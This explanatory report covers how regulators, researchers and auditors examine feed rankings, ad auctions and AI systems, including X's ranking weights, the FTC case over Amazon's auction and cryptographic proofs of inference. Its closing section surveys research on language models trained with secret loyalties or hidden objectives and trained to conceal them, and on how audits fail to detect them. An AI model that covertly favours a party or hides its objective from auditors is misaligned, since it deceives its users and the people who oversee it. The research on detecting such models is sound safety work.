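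These duties will soon apply to ChatGPT. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest services, designated it a very large search engine in August 2026, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must comply by the end of December, according to PPC Land, and will then need a public library of ChatGPT ads. Since its system chooses ads partly from the conversation, the most informative "targeting parameter" in an entry may be only a topic. The library will not include the answers shown above the ads.

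### Political ads and the companies that stopped selling them

Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising, requires more disclosure and has applied in full since October 2025. A political ad must carry a label and a notice that gives the sponsor, the amount spent and the election it concerns. If personal data was used to target or deliver the ad online, the notice must also explain the logic and main parameters of the targeting or delivery, including whether an AI system was involved. Because delivery is covered too, a voter could in principle learn that the platform had narrowed the audience further than the campaign asked.

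Google and Meta, the two largest sellers of online ads, chose instead to stop running political ads in the EU. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025, and both complained of legal uncertainty and complexity. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube no longer accept political ads there, so the law produces no new disclosures about political ads on those platforms. Parties can still post on them, and the feed's ranking determines who sees the posts.

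### What X published, and when

For ranked feeds, Article 27 of the DSA requires only that a platform describe the main parameters of its recommender system and the reasons for their relative importance. A description such as "we consider how likely you are to comment" would be true whether a comment was worth one point or 30, as it was at Facebook in 2018. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, which auditors can compare with the main feed.

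X has gone well beyond this, in stages.

| Release | What X published | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ranking code and the weight of each reaction | Training data and the working models |
| January 2026 | The structure of a new system and the reactions it predicts | Weights, trained model, training data |
| May 2026 | Code that outsiders can run, with a small trained model | Weights, full-size model |
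| August 2026 | Weights, filters and rules that limit a post's visibility | Full-size model, ads auction, some cutoffs |

In 2023, Twitter became the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. A reply that drew a response from the original author counted as much as 75 retweets. On the same scale, where a retweet counted as 1, a report counted as −369, according to heloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. With those weights, a 1% chance that someone would report a post cancelled out a 4.9% chance of such a reply.

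The 2023 code also gave paying subscribers a bonus. It could double their score among people who did not follow them and quadruple it among those who did, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* (2023). Readers could not have discovered this from an individual post. But the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that doubling a score does not double a post's reach. Reach also depends on how users react and how the algorithm responds to those reactions, so the true boost could be less than twofold or more than fourfold. Only Twitter could have measured it, by running an experiment.

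Another part of the code counted how often Twitter served posts from particular groups of users, with a special tag for posts by Elon Musk. Twitter removed this code after outsiders noticed it. Wiedemann says that earlier versions openly favored Musk's posts. The tag is weaker evidence of favoritism, since it measured his reach and did not raise his score, but it suggests that somebody at the company wanted to know how his posts were doing. Managers could use such a count to reject any change that reduced his reach, and the decision would not appear in the scoring formula.

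### Security reasons

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that on 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish all the code X uses to recommend ordinary posts and ads, and to do so again every four weeks with notes on the changes. The first release showed that a model based on Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, predicts the reactions used in X's scoring formula. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, readers could see that a block lowers a post's score and a reply raises it, but not by how much.

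X said it had left out the weights "for security reasons". The usual worry is that people who know the weights will write posts to exploit them, and there was some basis for it. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that users posted long threads of advice on how to go viral as soon as the code appeared. But John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said the users could not possibly have based their conclusions on what X had released.

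Thickstun called the code "redacted" and said it gave a pretense of transparency because nobody could use it for real oversight. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it runs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon most wanted the training data, since a model trained on biased data may be biased regardless of the code around it.

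Musk argued that an imperfect system is better in public view. He called the algorithm "dumb" and wrote that people could at least watch X struggle to improve it, and that no other social media company allowed this. X did disclose more than its rivals, as heise online also concluded, but the critics were right that the release was of limited use to outsiders. The political slant that Gauthier and colleagues measured could have come from the weights, the training data or the trained model, and X had withheld all three.

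In May, X added a version of its feed algorithm that people could run themselves. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) lists a complete pipeline from finding posts to ranking them. A researcher could give it an invented user who likes sports and see what it recommends. But the released model had only four layers and the production model was larger, so the two might rank the same posts differently. helloai found no rule in the May code that boosted Musk, but noted that the withheld weights could contain one.

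### What the weights add

X published the weights on 13 August 2026. It also released the code that filters posts or limits their visibility, and a tool that shows people the labels on their own accounts and posts. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company said it wanted users to be able to judge "whether the system is fair, and why they see particular content". X had evidently decided that its security reasons no longer outweighed this aim. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026) noted that X also said it would consider code changes from outsiders.

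Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link then counted 40 times as much as a like. X has kept changing the numbers since. These are some of the points in the code of early December 2026, as an X user, Mick, read it in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

| Predicted reaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Copies the link | 20 |
| Sends the post in a direct message | 5 |
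| Likes | 0.708 |
| Clicks | 0.274 |
| Bookmarks | 0 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Taps "not interested" | −55.72 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

X multiplies each reaction's points by its predicted chance, so a large point value does not always mean a large influence. If X predicts a 1% chance that a user will mark a post "not interested", the post needs a 79% chance of a like to make up for it. A report subtracts four times as many points, but if its predicted chance is 1 in 100,000, it lowers the score by less than a 0.4% chance of a like would raise it. To know which reactions affect the feed most, an auditor would also need the model's typical predictions.

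Even so, the weights help with cases like systems A and B, which chose the same messages although one had a high share weight and the other predicted too many shares. An auditor of X can now look up the weight and concentrate on the predictions. The published history also shows when weights changed. The penalty for "not interested" rose in four steps from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in December, and a researcher who ran test accounts all autumn could check whether the feeds changed at the same times.

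None of these weights is tied to a party. If X still favours conservative posts, the cause is more likely to be in the reactions the model predicts for them, or in the filters. X also doesn't explain the weights. For example, a mute counts almost twice as much against a post as a block does. X may think that people block authors for reasons unrelated to the post, or it may have tried several values and kept the ones that raised one of its own metrics.

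*What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August release, lists the remaining gaps, including the working model's trained parameters, the ads auction, the instructions given to the AI system that labels posts, and several cutoffs that X had replaced with the placeholder 9.99. In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, and its code describes a rule that gives such posts no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the rule is on, because the public files omit the last switch that controls it.

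Nobody can tell from a public file whether X's servers run the same code, either. Musk seems to have recognised this, since in July he promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to let outside reviewers check that it matches what is running, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). Reviewers would have to repeat this check often, since one December release changed 211 files, by Mick's count.

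### Data for researchers

Researchers need data more than code to learn what a platform shows people. Article 40 of the DSA gives them two ways to get it. Those who meet certain conditions can get data that is already public, and those vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or minors. The results of a platform's own experiments with its weights would be especially valuable.

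Access has limited use if the data has unexplained gaps. In *Forgetful by Design?*, Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025) tested YouTube's search tool for collecting data through software by running eleven queries every week for six months. The number of videos they could find from a given period fell sharply once the videos were 20 to 60 days old, and the same query returned different videos at different times.

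A researcher could easily misread such gaps. Suppose two parties each posted 1,000 videos, the first recently and the second two months ago, and the search returns 600 of the first party's and 200 of the second's. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the second party had hardly campaigned or that YouTube had removed its videos, and nothing in the results would reveal the mistake. Rieder and colleagues concluded that the tool is not adequate for robust research, including the kind that the DSA is meant to support. A tool built to return recent videos would produce these gaps even if nobody intended to hinder researchers.

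### Audits, fines and preliminary findings

The DSA also requires the largest services to undergo an independent audit every year. The auditor can demand internal data and explanations that no outside researcher would get, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor. The audit assesses whether the platform has complied with the Act, so an auditor can confirm that a feed's description lists its main parameters correctly without asking what the company hopes to gain from them.

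The Commission has stronger powers. It can require a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, and order access to them. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes, and ordered the company to preserve documents about future changes until the end of that year. A year later the Commission widened its investigation to cover X's switch to ranking with Grok.

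The Commission's first DSA fine on X, in December 2025, was €120 million for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate ad library and obstacles to researchers' use of public data. It did not settle whether X's feed favours anyone. heise online suggested that X published its code in January 2026 partly to placate regulators, which is plausible, though publishing code would not have fixed any of the three breaches. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported. If X carries out the plan, outsiders should find it easier to study the platform.

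The European Commission's case against TikTok does concern the feed. On 6 November 2026 it announced, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, that the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender system appears to break the Act. The more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends, which can harm minors and vulnerable adults. AutoLike produced much the same effect with a test account. TikTok can contest the findings before the Commission decides.

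The findings are about how TikTok assessed and reduced this risk, so the Commission does not have to show that TikTok wanted anyone to watch sad videos, or even which weights produced the pattern. The Commission could therefore issue a final decision against TikTok without learning the feed's objective.

### The price of a click on Amazon

On 31 August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 state attorneys general sued Amazon, using internal documents to allege that for more than seven years the company described one auction rule to advertisers and ran another. No court has ruled on the allegations, which PPC Land describes in detail.

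Amazon told advertisers that the winner of an ad auction pays slightly more than the runner-up's bid. If the top bids were $2 and $1, a click would cost $1.01. According to the complaint, Amazon then applied an undisclosed "soft reserve", its own estimate of what the slot was worth. Leaving out the extra cent, the alleged rule amounts to

price = the smaller of b₁ and max(b₂, r)

where b₁ is the winning bid, b₂ is the runner-up's and r is the soft reserve. With a soft reserve of $1.60, the click costs $1.60 instead of $1.01. With one of $3, it costs the full $2. An ordinary reserve price of $3 would have kept the $2 bid out of the auction, but a soft reserve lets it win and then raises the price.

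The complaint says that winners paid their full bid on 4% of clicks in autumn 2020 and on 79.1% in 2024. The rule changed the price but not the winner, so someone who looked only at the ads would have found nothing unusual. The advertisers received totals for each keyword, not the price of each click.

Amazon says that it overcharged nobody and that no advertiser ever paid more than its bid. It adds that reserve pricing is common, and that its average price per click for Sponsored Products, its ads in search results, was flat between 2019 and 2024 after adjusting for inflation. It also says that about 92% of the winning ads in that format in 2024 did not have the highest bid, because Amazon also weighs relevance.

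The fact that advertisers never pay more than they bid does not answer the main allegation, because that would also be true under the alleged rule. Advertisers who expect to pay a cent more than the runner-up's bid can safely bid the most a click is worth to them, but they will want to bid less if they expect to pay their own bid. Flat prices don't settle the matter either, because prices might have fallen under the rule that Amazon advertised.

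### Why documents can show intent

An advertiser could have tested for the rule from outside by raising a winning bid from $2 to $3 and watching the price. Under the advertised rule the price would stay at $1.01, but with a soft reserve of $3 it would rise to $3. She would have to repeat the test many times because her rivals' bids also change. Even a perfect test would show only how Amazon set prices, not why they might differ from the advertised rule. A company might hide a rule, describe it carelessly or forget to update an old web page.

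Internal documents can separate these explanations because people write down what they know and why they are acting before outsiders ask. According to the complaint, Amazon's auction team removed a limit on the surcharge on 10 December 2021, and prices climbed for five days. More than 20 agencies and advertisers complained, and on 20 December the team drafted a reply attributing the rise to Black Friday and Cyber Monday. An advertiser can't tell a price rise caused by holiday demand from one caused by a surcharge, and an employee had written in 2018 that holiday demand masked the price increases. A record of the change, followed by a reply attributing the rise to the holidays, is much more likely if staff meant to conceal the surcharge than if they had merely forgotten to mention it.

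Documents need to be read as carefully as any other evidence. The FTC chose which ones to quote, and Amazon calls them outdated training materials and "stray internal emails". One employee's message may not reflect what senior managers wanted. In February 2022 a product manager objected that a revised summary wrongly implied that Amazon Ads had played no part in the price changes, so staff disagreed about what to tell people.

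A written reason can also be misleading. In July 2023, when prices during Amazon's Prime Day sale fell below expectations, the auction team got permission to raise its limit on the surcharge. The stated purpose on the form was to maintain advertisers' return on their spending, although a higher price per click lowers that return unless sales rise to match. People who expect an investigation can also choose their words. The complaint alleges that in April 2024 someone told an Amazon scientist to remove "surcharge" from a slide. Three months later a team asked ChatGPT for alternatives, considered options including "profit extraction lever", and settled on "performance premium".

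## Decision logs and how an auditor would use them

The case against Amazon relies on slides, emails and forms that employees wrote for other purposes. An operator could also keep a decision log, which records the options its system could have shown, how it scored each one and which it chose. With a good log, an auditor can check whether the system followed its declared objective and estimate what a different choice would have achieved.

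### One entry

In Dana's feed, the celebrity clip displaced the bakery's photo after the operator lowered the weight of a like from 2 to 0.5. Suppose the feed also picks a post at random 10% of the time. A useful log entry for that choice would record the following.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 7.02 pm | Which settings applied |
| Candidate pool | Bakery photo, celebrity clip | Whether the photo lost or was never an option |
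| Filters applied | None affected either post | Whether a rule decided the result before the scoring |
| Predictions (click, like, "see less") | Photo 0.20, 0.15, 0.005; clip 0.30, 0.10, 0.01 | Whether the system expected Dana to prefer the clip |
| Weights and model version | 1, 0.5, −10; model 212 | Whether the operator's priorities decided the result |
| Propensity | 0.95 | How to estimate what another rule would have achieved |
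| Choice | Clip | What Dana received |
| Outcome | Scrolled past | Whether the predictions were accurate |

The pool should include the posts that filters later removed, because otherwise an auditor could miss a filter's effect. A chatbot's log entry also needs the operator's instructions and anything one model call passed to the next, since the answering model in Li's test never received the original objective.

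Instagram scores about 500 posts each time someone opens the feed, so a complete log would be enormous. An operator could keep full entries for a random sample of decisions, as long as it cannot influence which ones enter the sample.

### Who changed the weight

Dana's entry shows that a like counted for 0.5, but not why. To find out why, the auditor needs a change log that records who proposed and approved each change to the objective, when they did so, and which test results they had seen.

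Suppose the operator had tested weights of 2, 1 and 0.5. Compared with a weight of 2, a weight of 1 kept people in the app 1.5% longer and did not affect how they rated the feed in a survey. A weight of 0.5 kept them there 2% longer but lowered their ratings. If the managers saw these results and chose 0.5, they valued the extra 0.5% of time more than their users' opinion of the feed.

The test results matter because a written reason can mislead, as the form at Amazon may have done, and because the results show which alternatives the managers rejected. X's public code history shows the dates and sizes of its weight changes, but not the experiments behind them.

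### Replaying the decisions

To replay a decision, an auditor applies the declared weights to the logged predictions and checks whether the system chose the candidate with the highest score. She then counts the mismatches.

Some mismatches are normal. If every decision has two candidates and the system picks at random 10% of the time, it will choose the lower-scoring one in 5% of decisions. In 10,000 decisions, the auditor should find about 500 such mismatches, and chance alone would rarely push the count below 457 or above 543. If she finds 900, about 400 need another explanation. If most of those put the same sponsor's posts on top, the system probably has an undeclared rule that favours the sponsor.

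A replay doesn't test the predictions, so an operator could pass it by inflating them for one publisher's posts. This would have the same effect as a hidden bonus. The outcome field lets the auditor check for this by comparing the predictions with how often people actually clicked or shared.

Replaying a chatbot is harder because the auditor has to run the model again. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the results of ordinary floating-point arithmetic can change with the software, the number of requests the server handles together and the order in which it adds numbers. One different word can then change every later word. A mismatch in a chatbot's reply is therefore weaker evidence of tampering than a mismatch in a feed's simple sum.

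### Estimating what the other message would have done

An auditor can also use the log to estimate the results that a rule the operator never used would have produced. This is called off-policy evaluation, and it relies on the propensities.

Suppose an operator says that its system maximises clicks. The system sends each of 1,000 similar people one of two messages at random, with a propensity of 0.8 for message 1 and 0.2 for message 2. Message 1 goes to 800 people, of whom 40 click, and message 2 goes to 200, of whom 20 click. Dividing the clicks by the propensities estimates how many there would have been if all 1,000 people had received the same message:

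message 1: 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50

message 2: 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100

Message 1 got more clicks only because the system sent it to four times as many people. The system is said to maximise clicks, yet it favoured the message with the lower click rate. It collected 60 clicks, about 40 fewer than would be expected if it had sent everyone message 2.

The estimate is based on only 60 clicks in total, so the true difference between the two click rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 9.4 percentage points. The auditor should collect more data before she accuses anyone.

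In this example, she could have compared the click rates of 5% and 10% directly. That comparison stops working when propensities differ from person to person, as they do in most systems. In the next example, the system is more likely to send message 1 to younger people and message 2 to older people.

| Recipients | Message | Propensity | Sent | Clicks | Clicks ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
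| 500 younger people | 1 | 0.8 | 400 | 40 | 50 |
| | 2 | 0.2 | 100 | 12 | 60 |
| 500 older people | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| | 2 | 0.8 | 400 | 12 | 15 |

Message 2 did better in both age groups, even though it got only 24 clicks to message 1's 42. Each message went to 500 people, but most of the younger people received message 1, and younger people click more on both messages. Adding up the last column corrects for this and gives 60 clicks per 1,000 people for message 1 and 75 for message 2.

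The method fails if the system never shows one of the messages, because there are no clicks to divide. It is also unreliable when a propensity is very small. At 0.02, each click counts as 50, so a few chance clicks can change the result. An operator could record false propensities, but the auditor can compare them with the number of messages sent. For example, the log is wrong if it gives message 2 a propensity of 0.2 but only 100 of 1,000 people received it.

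### Innocent explanations

The operator may have a good reason for favouring message 1 four to one; perhaps the system was still exploring and had not yet learned that message 2 was better. If so, the early predictions would show a low click rate for message 2, and its propensity should rise as clicks came in. If the system was already predicting a click rate of 10% for message 2 and 5% for message 1, and the propensities did not change, exploration is a poor explanation.

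A budget could also explain the split. If each copy of message 2 contained a voucher and the operator had only 200 vouchers, the log should show message 2 leaving the pool once the vouchers ran out. If the operator spread the vouchers over the week instead, the propensity could stay at 0.2, but the log entries should record the limit.

Or a safety rule might hold back message 2 because its headline is misleading. The filter field should then identify the rule, and the auditor can check whether it also held back other messages with misleading headlines. She should be suspicious of a rule that affects only one sender.

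Message 2 might also cause more people to unsubscribe. If so, the weights should include a penalty for unsubscribing, and "maximises clicks" was an incomplete description of the objective.

If the log rules out all of these, the auditor can say that the system does not behave as if it were maximising clicks. She still does not know what it is maximising, but she can put a lower limit on how much the operator values the other benefit. For message 1 to score higher than message 2, each copy of message 1 must give the operator something extra that it values at 0.05 clicks or more. She can look for this benefit by comparing many pairs of messages and checking what the favoured ones have in common.

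### Aims set before the log begins

A log can miss an objective that the operator set at an earlier stage. The operator who sent election reminders only to Blue voters could have uploaded a list of Blue phone numbers for the reminders and a list of Red ones for the library notices. Every entry would then show one candidate with a propensity of 1, and a replay would find no mismatches.

The same applies to the training label. LinkedIn's α sets the weight of an application that recruiters ignore, and the model learns to predict a score that already includes that weight. Replaying the notifications would confirm that LinkedIn notified the members with the highest scores, whatever the value of α. The change log therefore has to cover recipient lists, candidate pools and training labels as well as weights.

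### Showing that nobody rewrote the log

An operator that keeps its own log could edit it before an audit. To rule this out, the operator can publish a commitment, which fixes the log's contents without revealing them. The usual commitment is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing one number in the file changes the hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible.

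If the operator publishes a hash of its log every night, an auditor can later calculate the hash of the file she receives and compare the two. A match shows that nobody has changed the log since that night. The operator could still have written false entries to begin with, so she should also compare some entries with what users saw, for example through the browser extensions that researchers already use.

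Operators can commit to a model in the same way. They can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model produced a certain output without revealing its weights. The proof establishes that the operator knows some hidden weights w for which both of these statements hold:

hash(w) = C

model(x, w) = y

Here C is the published hash, x is the input and y is the output. Anyone with C, x and y can check the proof.

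*Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2023) applied this to the type of model that ranks tweets. Twitter had just published its ranking code but not its trained model. Kang and colleagues produced proofs for an example model of the same design, and a laptop could check one in 8.4 milliseconds. They suggested that a user who suspects Twitter of suppressing a tweet could ask for proofs of its score and of the scores of the tweets in her feed. If the missing tweet scored higher than the ones she saw, something other than the ranking model kept it out.

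That could be a filter or the step that builds the candidate pool, and the proofs covered neither. Kang and colleagues suggest using other cryptographic tools for those stages.

### Asking a question about a hidden model

Auditors can also use proofs to get answers to broader questions. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), an operator first publishes hashes of its training data and trained model, with a proof that training on that data produced that model. An auditor then sends a question as a program. The operator runs the program on the hidden data or model and returns the answer with a proof that it ran the program correctly.

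The researchers tried this on a small film recommender trained on about 900,000 ratings. One audit tested for censorship by estimating where the model ranked a given film among all the others. Scoring a random sample of films is enough for this, and a standard formula gives the sample size:

n = ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With δ at 10%, an error of at most 5 percentage points requires 600 samples, and an error of at most 1 point requires 14,979. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used these sample sizes, and the audits cost $0.42 and $10.59.

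A counterfactual audit measures how the recommendations would change if the operator had trained the model differently. It requires training the model twice, and cost $8,456 when Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested it. They note that this is 0.07% of the average cost of a financial audit at a large US company, but the comparison is too favourable because a large company's recommender is far bigger than the one they tested.

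They also acknowledge that the method does not protect against an operator or anyone else who manipulates the training data. Proving that a model was trained on a certain dataset does not help if that dataset already favours a sponsor. A full audit of Twitter would also need proof that the data going into the model was valid.

### What proofs for chatbots cost

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) described proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters as computationally prohibitive, but they became much more practical that November.

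Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. The developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one high-end graphics chip and that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds. FlashProve requires about 72 times as much work per chip as running the model normally, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

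By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of the reply. Solberg's system, Sable, covers every token and the random choices between possible words. It proves a request of 4,096 tokens on a model with 32 billion parameters for 6.4 cents, so an auditor could have an operator prove 1,000 randomly chosen replies for about $64. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak its weights. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

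Both systems prove the output of a modified model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version picks the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time, though it scores almost as well on standard tests. The operator has to serve the modified version to its users, or the proofs won't apply to the replies they received.

Some checks take less computation than a full proof. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to all the intermediate results of a computation and reveals only those along a path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds but covers only part of the computation. An operator can also run the model on secure hardware that certifies which software it ran, but the auditor has to trust the hardware. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs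 for audits on request, sampling for systems that make decisions constantly, and secure hardware where the parties trust it.

None of these proofs shows why an operator chose a model or its settings. The travel assistants that favoured airlines paying a commission ran on ordinary models, with the instruction to do so in the system prompt, so an operator could prove which model it used and still steer every customer toward those airlines.

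*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a commitment that covers hidden prompts and the rules for choosing words. An auditor could then confirm that Dana's and her neighbour's chatbots used prompts from the same commitment, but those prompts could still favour a sponsor. To detect this, the auditor would need the operator to reveal the prompts, and could check against the published commitment that they were the real ones.

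Song's design saves work by checking random parts of the computation. With the default settings, an operator could replace just under half of the words in every reply and still pass. The checks are adequate for catching a company that secretly runs a cheaper model, which is Song's main aim, but they could miss an operator who steers someone toward a product such as a kettle, because that may take only a few words.

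### Auditing the scores without seeing the people

Decision logs contain a lot of personal data. Dana's entry includes predictions of what she will like, and a few months of entries could reveal her politics or an illness. Removing her name may not protect her, because her activity could still identify her.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, designed an audit that avoids handing over such records. It has four steps:

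1. The auditor uploads a message and lists of people from the groups she wants to compare, such as men and women.
2. The platform calculates how relevant its model considers the message to each person.
3. The platform adds random noise and returns the distribution of scores for each group.
4. The auditor tests whether the distributions differ.

The noise follows a standard called differential privacy, under which adding or removing one person barely changes the result. Without the noise, a high score for an ad about disability insurance might reveal that someone on the list is disabled. The noise also makes the test less precise, so the auditor needs a larger sample. For the measure of fairness in job ads that Imana and colleagues studied, she needs about four times as many people, and at most 6.34 times as many.

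Unlike an audit that buys ads, this design does not require the auditor to guess anyone's race from a surname. Rival advertisers cannot affect the scores, but this also means she learns nothing about skew that comes from bids or budgets. A platform could also return scores from a fairer model than the one it uses, unless it had to prove that the scores came from the model in its published commitment.

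### What EU law requires operators to record

No EU law requires a general decision log of this kind, but several require parts of one.

The closest rule is Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising. Anyone who decides how to use personal data to target or deliver online political ads must keep records of the techniques and parameters involved. This requirement should cover the uploaded list of Blue voters in an online campaign, but it does not extend to the predictions and propensities behind each choice.

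The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Companies that develop or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The high-risk list includes systems intended to influence how people vote and systems that place targeted job ads. It excludes tools that only help to organise a campaign and whose output voters never see. A bot that texts voters to persuade them could therefore qualify, but a shopping assistant or an ordinary social media feed would not. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2027.

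The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain some filtering decisions. A platform that demotes a post for breaking its rules must give the person who posted it a reason, and all but the smallest platforms must also send that reason to a public database. The platform does not have to give a reason if the post only gets a low score. If a platform keeps no record of the other posts it could have shown, neither the Commission nor a vetted researcher can use the Act to obtain one.

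## Searching a language model for a concealed objective

An auditor could confirm every entry in a decision log and still miss an aim trained into the model. Suppose Dana's shopping assistant keeps recommending the $60 kettle because its operator trained the model on thousands of conversations that favour the kettle's maker. The system prompt could still tell the model to serve only the customer, and the operator could still prove that this model wrote every reply.

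A concealed objective would lie in the model's billions of parameters. These are also called weights, but unlike the weights in a feed's formula, no single one stands for a like, a share or a kettle maker. An auditor therefore has to infer the objective from the model's behaviour, training data or internal activity.

### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a trained tendency to covertly favour a particular party. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples of such parties, and says operators may be among those who don't know about the loyalty. For example, a travel company could deploy an assistant without knowing that someone at the model's developer had trained it to favour one airline. An auditor who finds a loyalty therefore still has to find out who trained it into the model.

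*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies loyalties by how often they activate and how much freedom the model has in acting on them. A narrow loyalty might make the assistant praise a particular kettle whenever a user mentions a first home. With a broad one, the assistant would look for ways to help the kettle's maker in every conversation.

The agenda's definition covers only loyalties that somebody intended. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, xAI, said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty under that definition, though users would have got the same answers if it had been intended.

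### A blind auditing game

Researchers can test audit methods by planting an objective themselves, so that they know the right answer. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that grades replies during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Teams with different levels of access then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

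Auditors could recover the objective with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable topics. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. Prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply and lets it continue, gave partial hints. The researchers also had the model write the user's next message, where it may reveal what it has learned to leave out of its own replies.

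A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the teams with AI agents that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to their behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

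The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied texts, which the suspect model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

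The agent failed partly because it often had the right evidence but drew no useful hypothesis from it. For one model that cheated on programming problems, a sparse autoencoder identified features related to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A tool meant to make the models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they did not have.

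Sparse autoencoders helped in Marks and colleagues' game but helped little here. A tool's success in one game is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a different model or for a different investigator.

### When auditors do not know who benefits

Lamerton and Roger studied a narrower and more dangerous behaviour. When harmful action would help one politician, their models encouraged users with extreme views to take it. Otherwise, the models behaved like ordinary assistants. The three main models encouraged harmful action in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

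The researchers then audited the models with five fixed black-box tests, including direct questions and prefilled replies. They varied how much the auditor knew.

| What the auditor knew | Replies that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, plus when the loyalty activates | 0% |
| The same, plus who benefits but not when it activates | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and test |

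Each test produced only 30 replies per model at each level of knowledge. A test that worked 5% of the time would still fail 30 times in a row about one time in five. But all five tests failed on all three models at all three lower levels, a total of 1,350 replies without a success. Each test used only ten prompts, so other prompts might have done better.

Auditors who knew when the loyalty activated did no better than those who knew almost nothing, but auditors who knew the politician's name had at least some chance of exposing the loyalty. An automated auditor that held longer conversations also failed without the name. When it knew both the name and the activating condition, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations. However, the smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of such conversations before any loyalty training.

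That result shows why an auditor needs to compare a model's behaviour across names. When Lamerton and Roger put different names into the fixed tests, one model showed the behaviour 18% of the time for the politician it favoured and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. This difference is better evidence of loyalty than any single alarming reply.

### How many conversations it takes

Suppose the shopping assistant's loyalty to the kettle maker shows in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. The chance of seeing no examples in n random conversations is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, so an auditor needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Dividing 3 by the rate gives approximately the same number. Reading 1,000 conversations might take a person several weeks and would give her less than a 10% chance of seeing an example.

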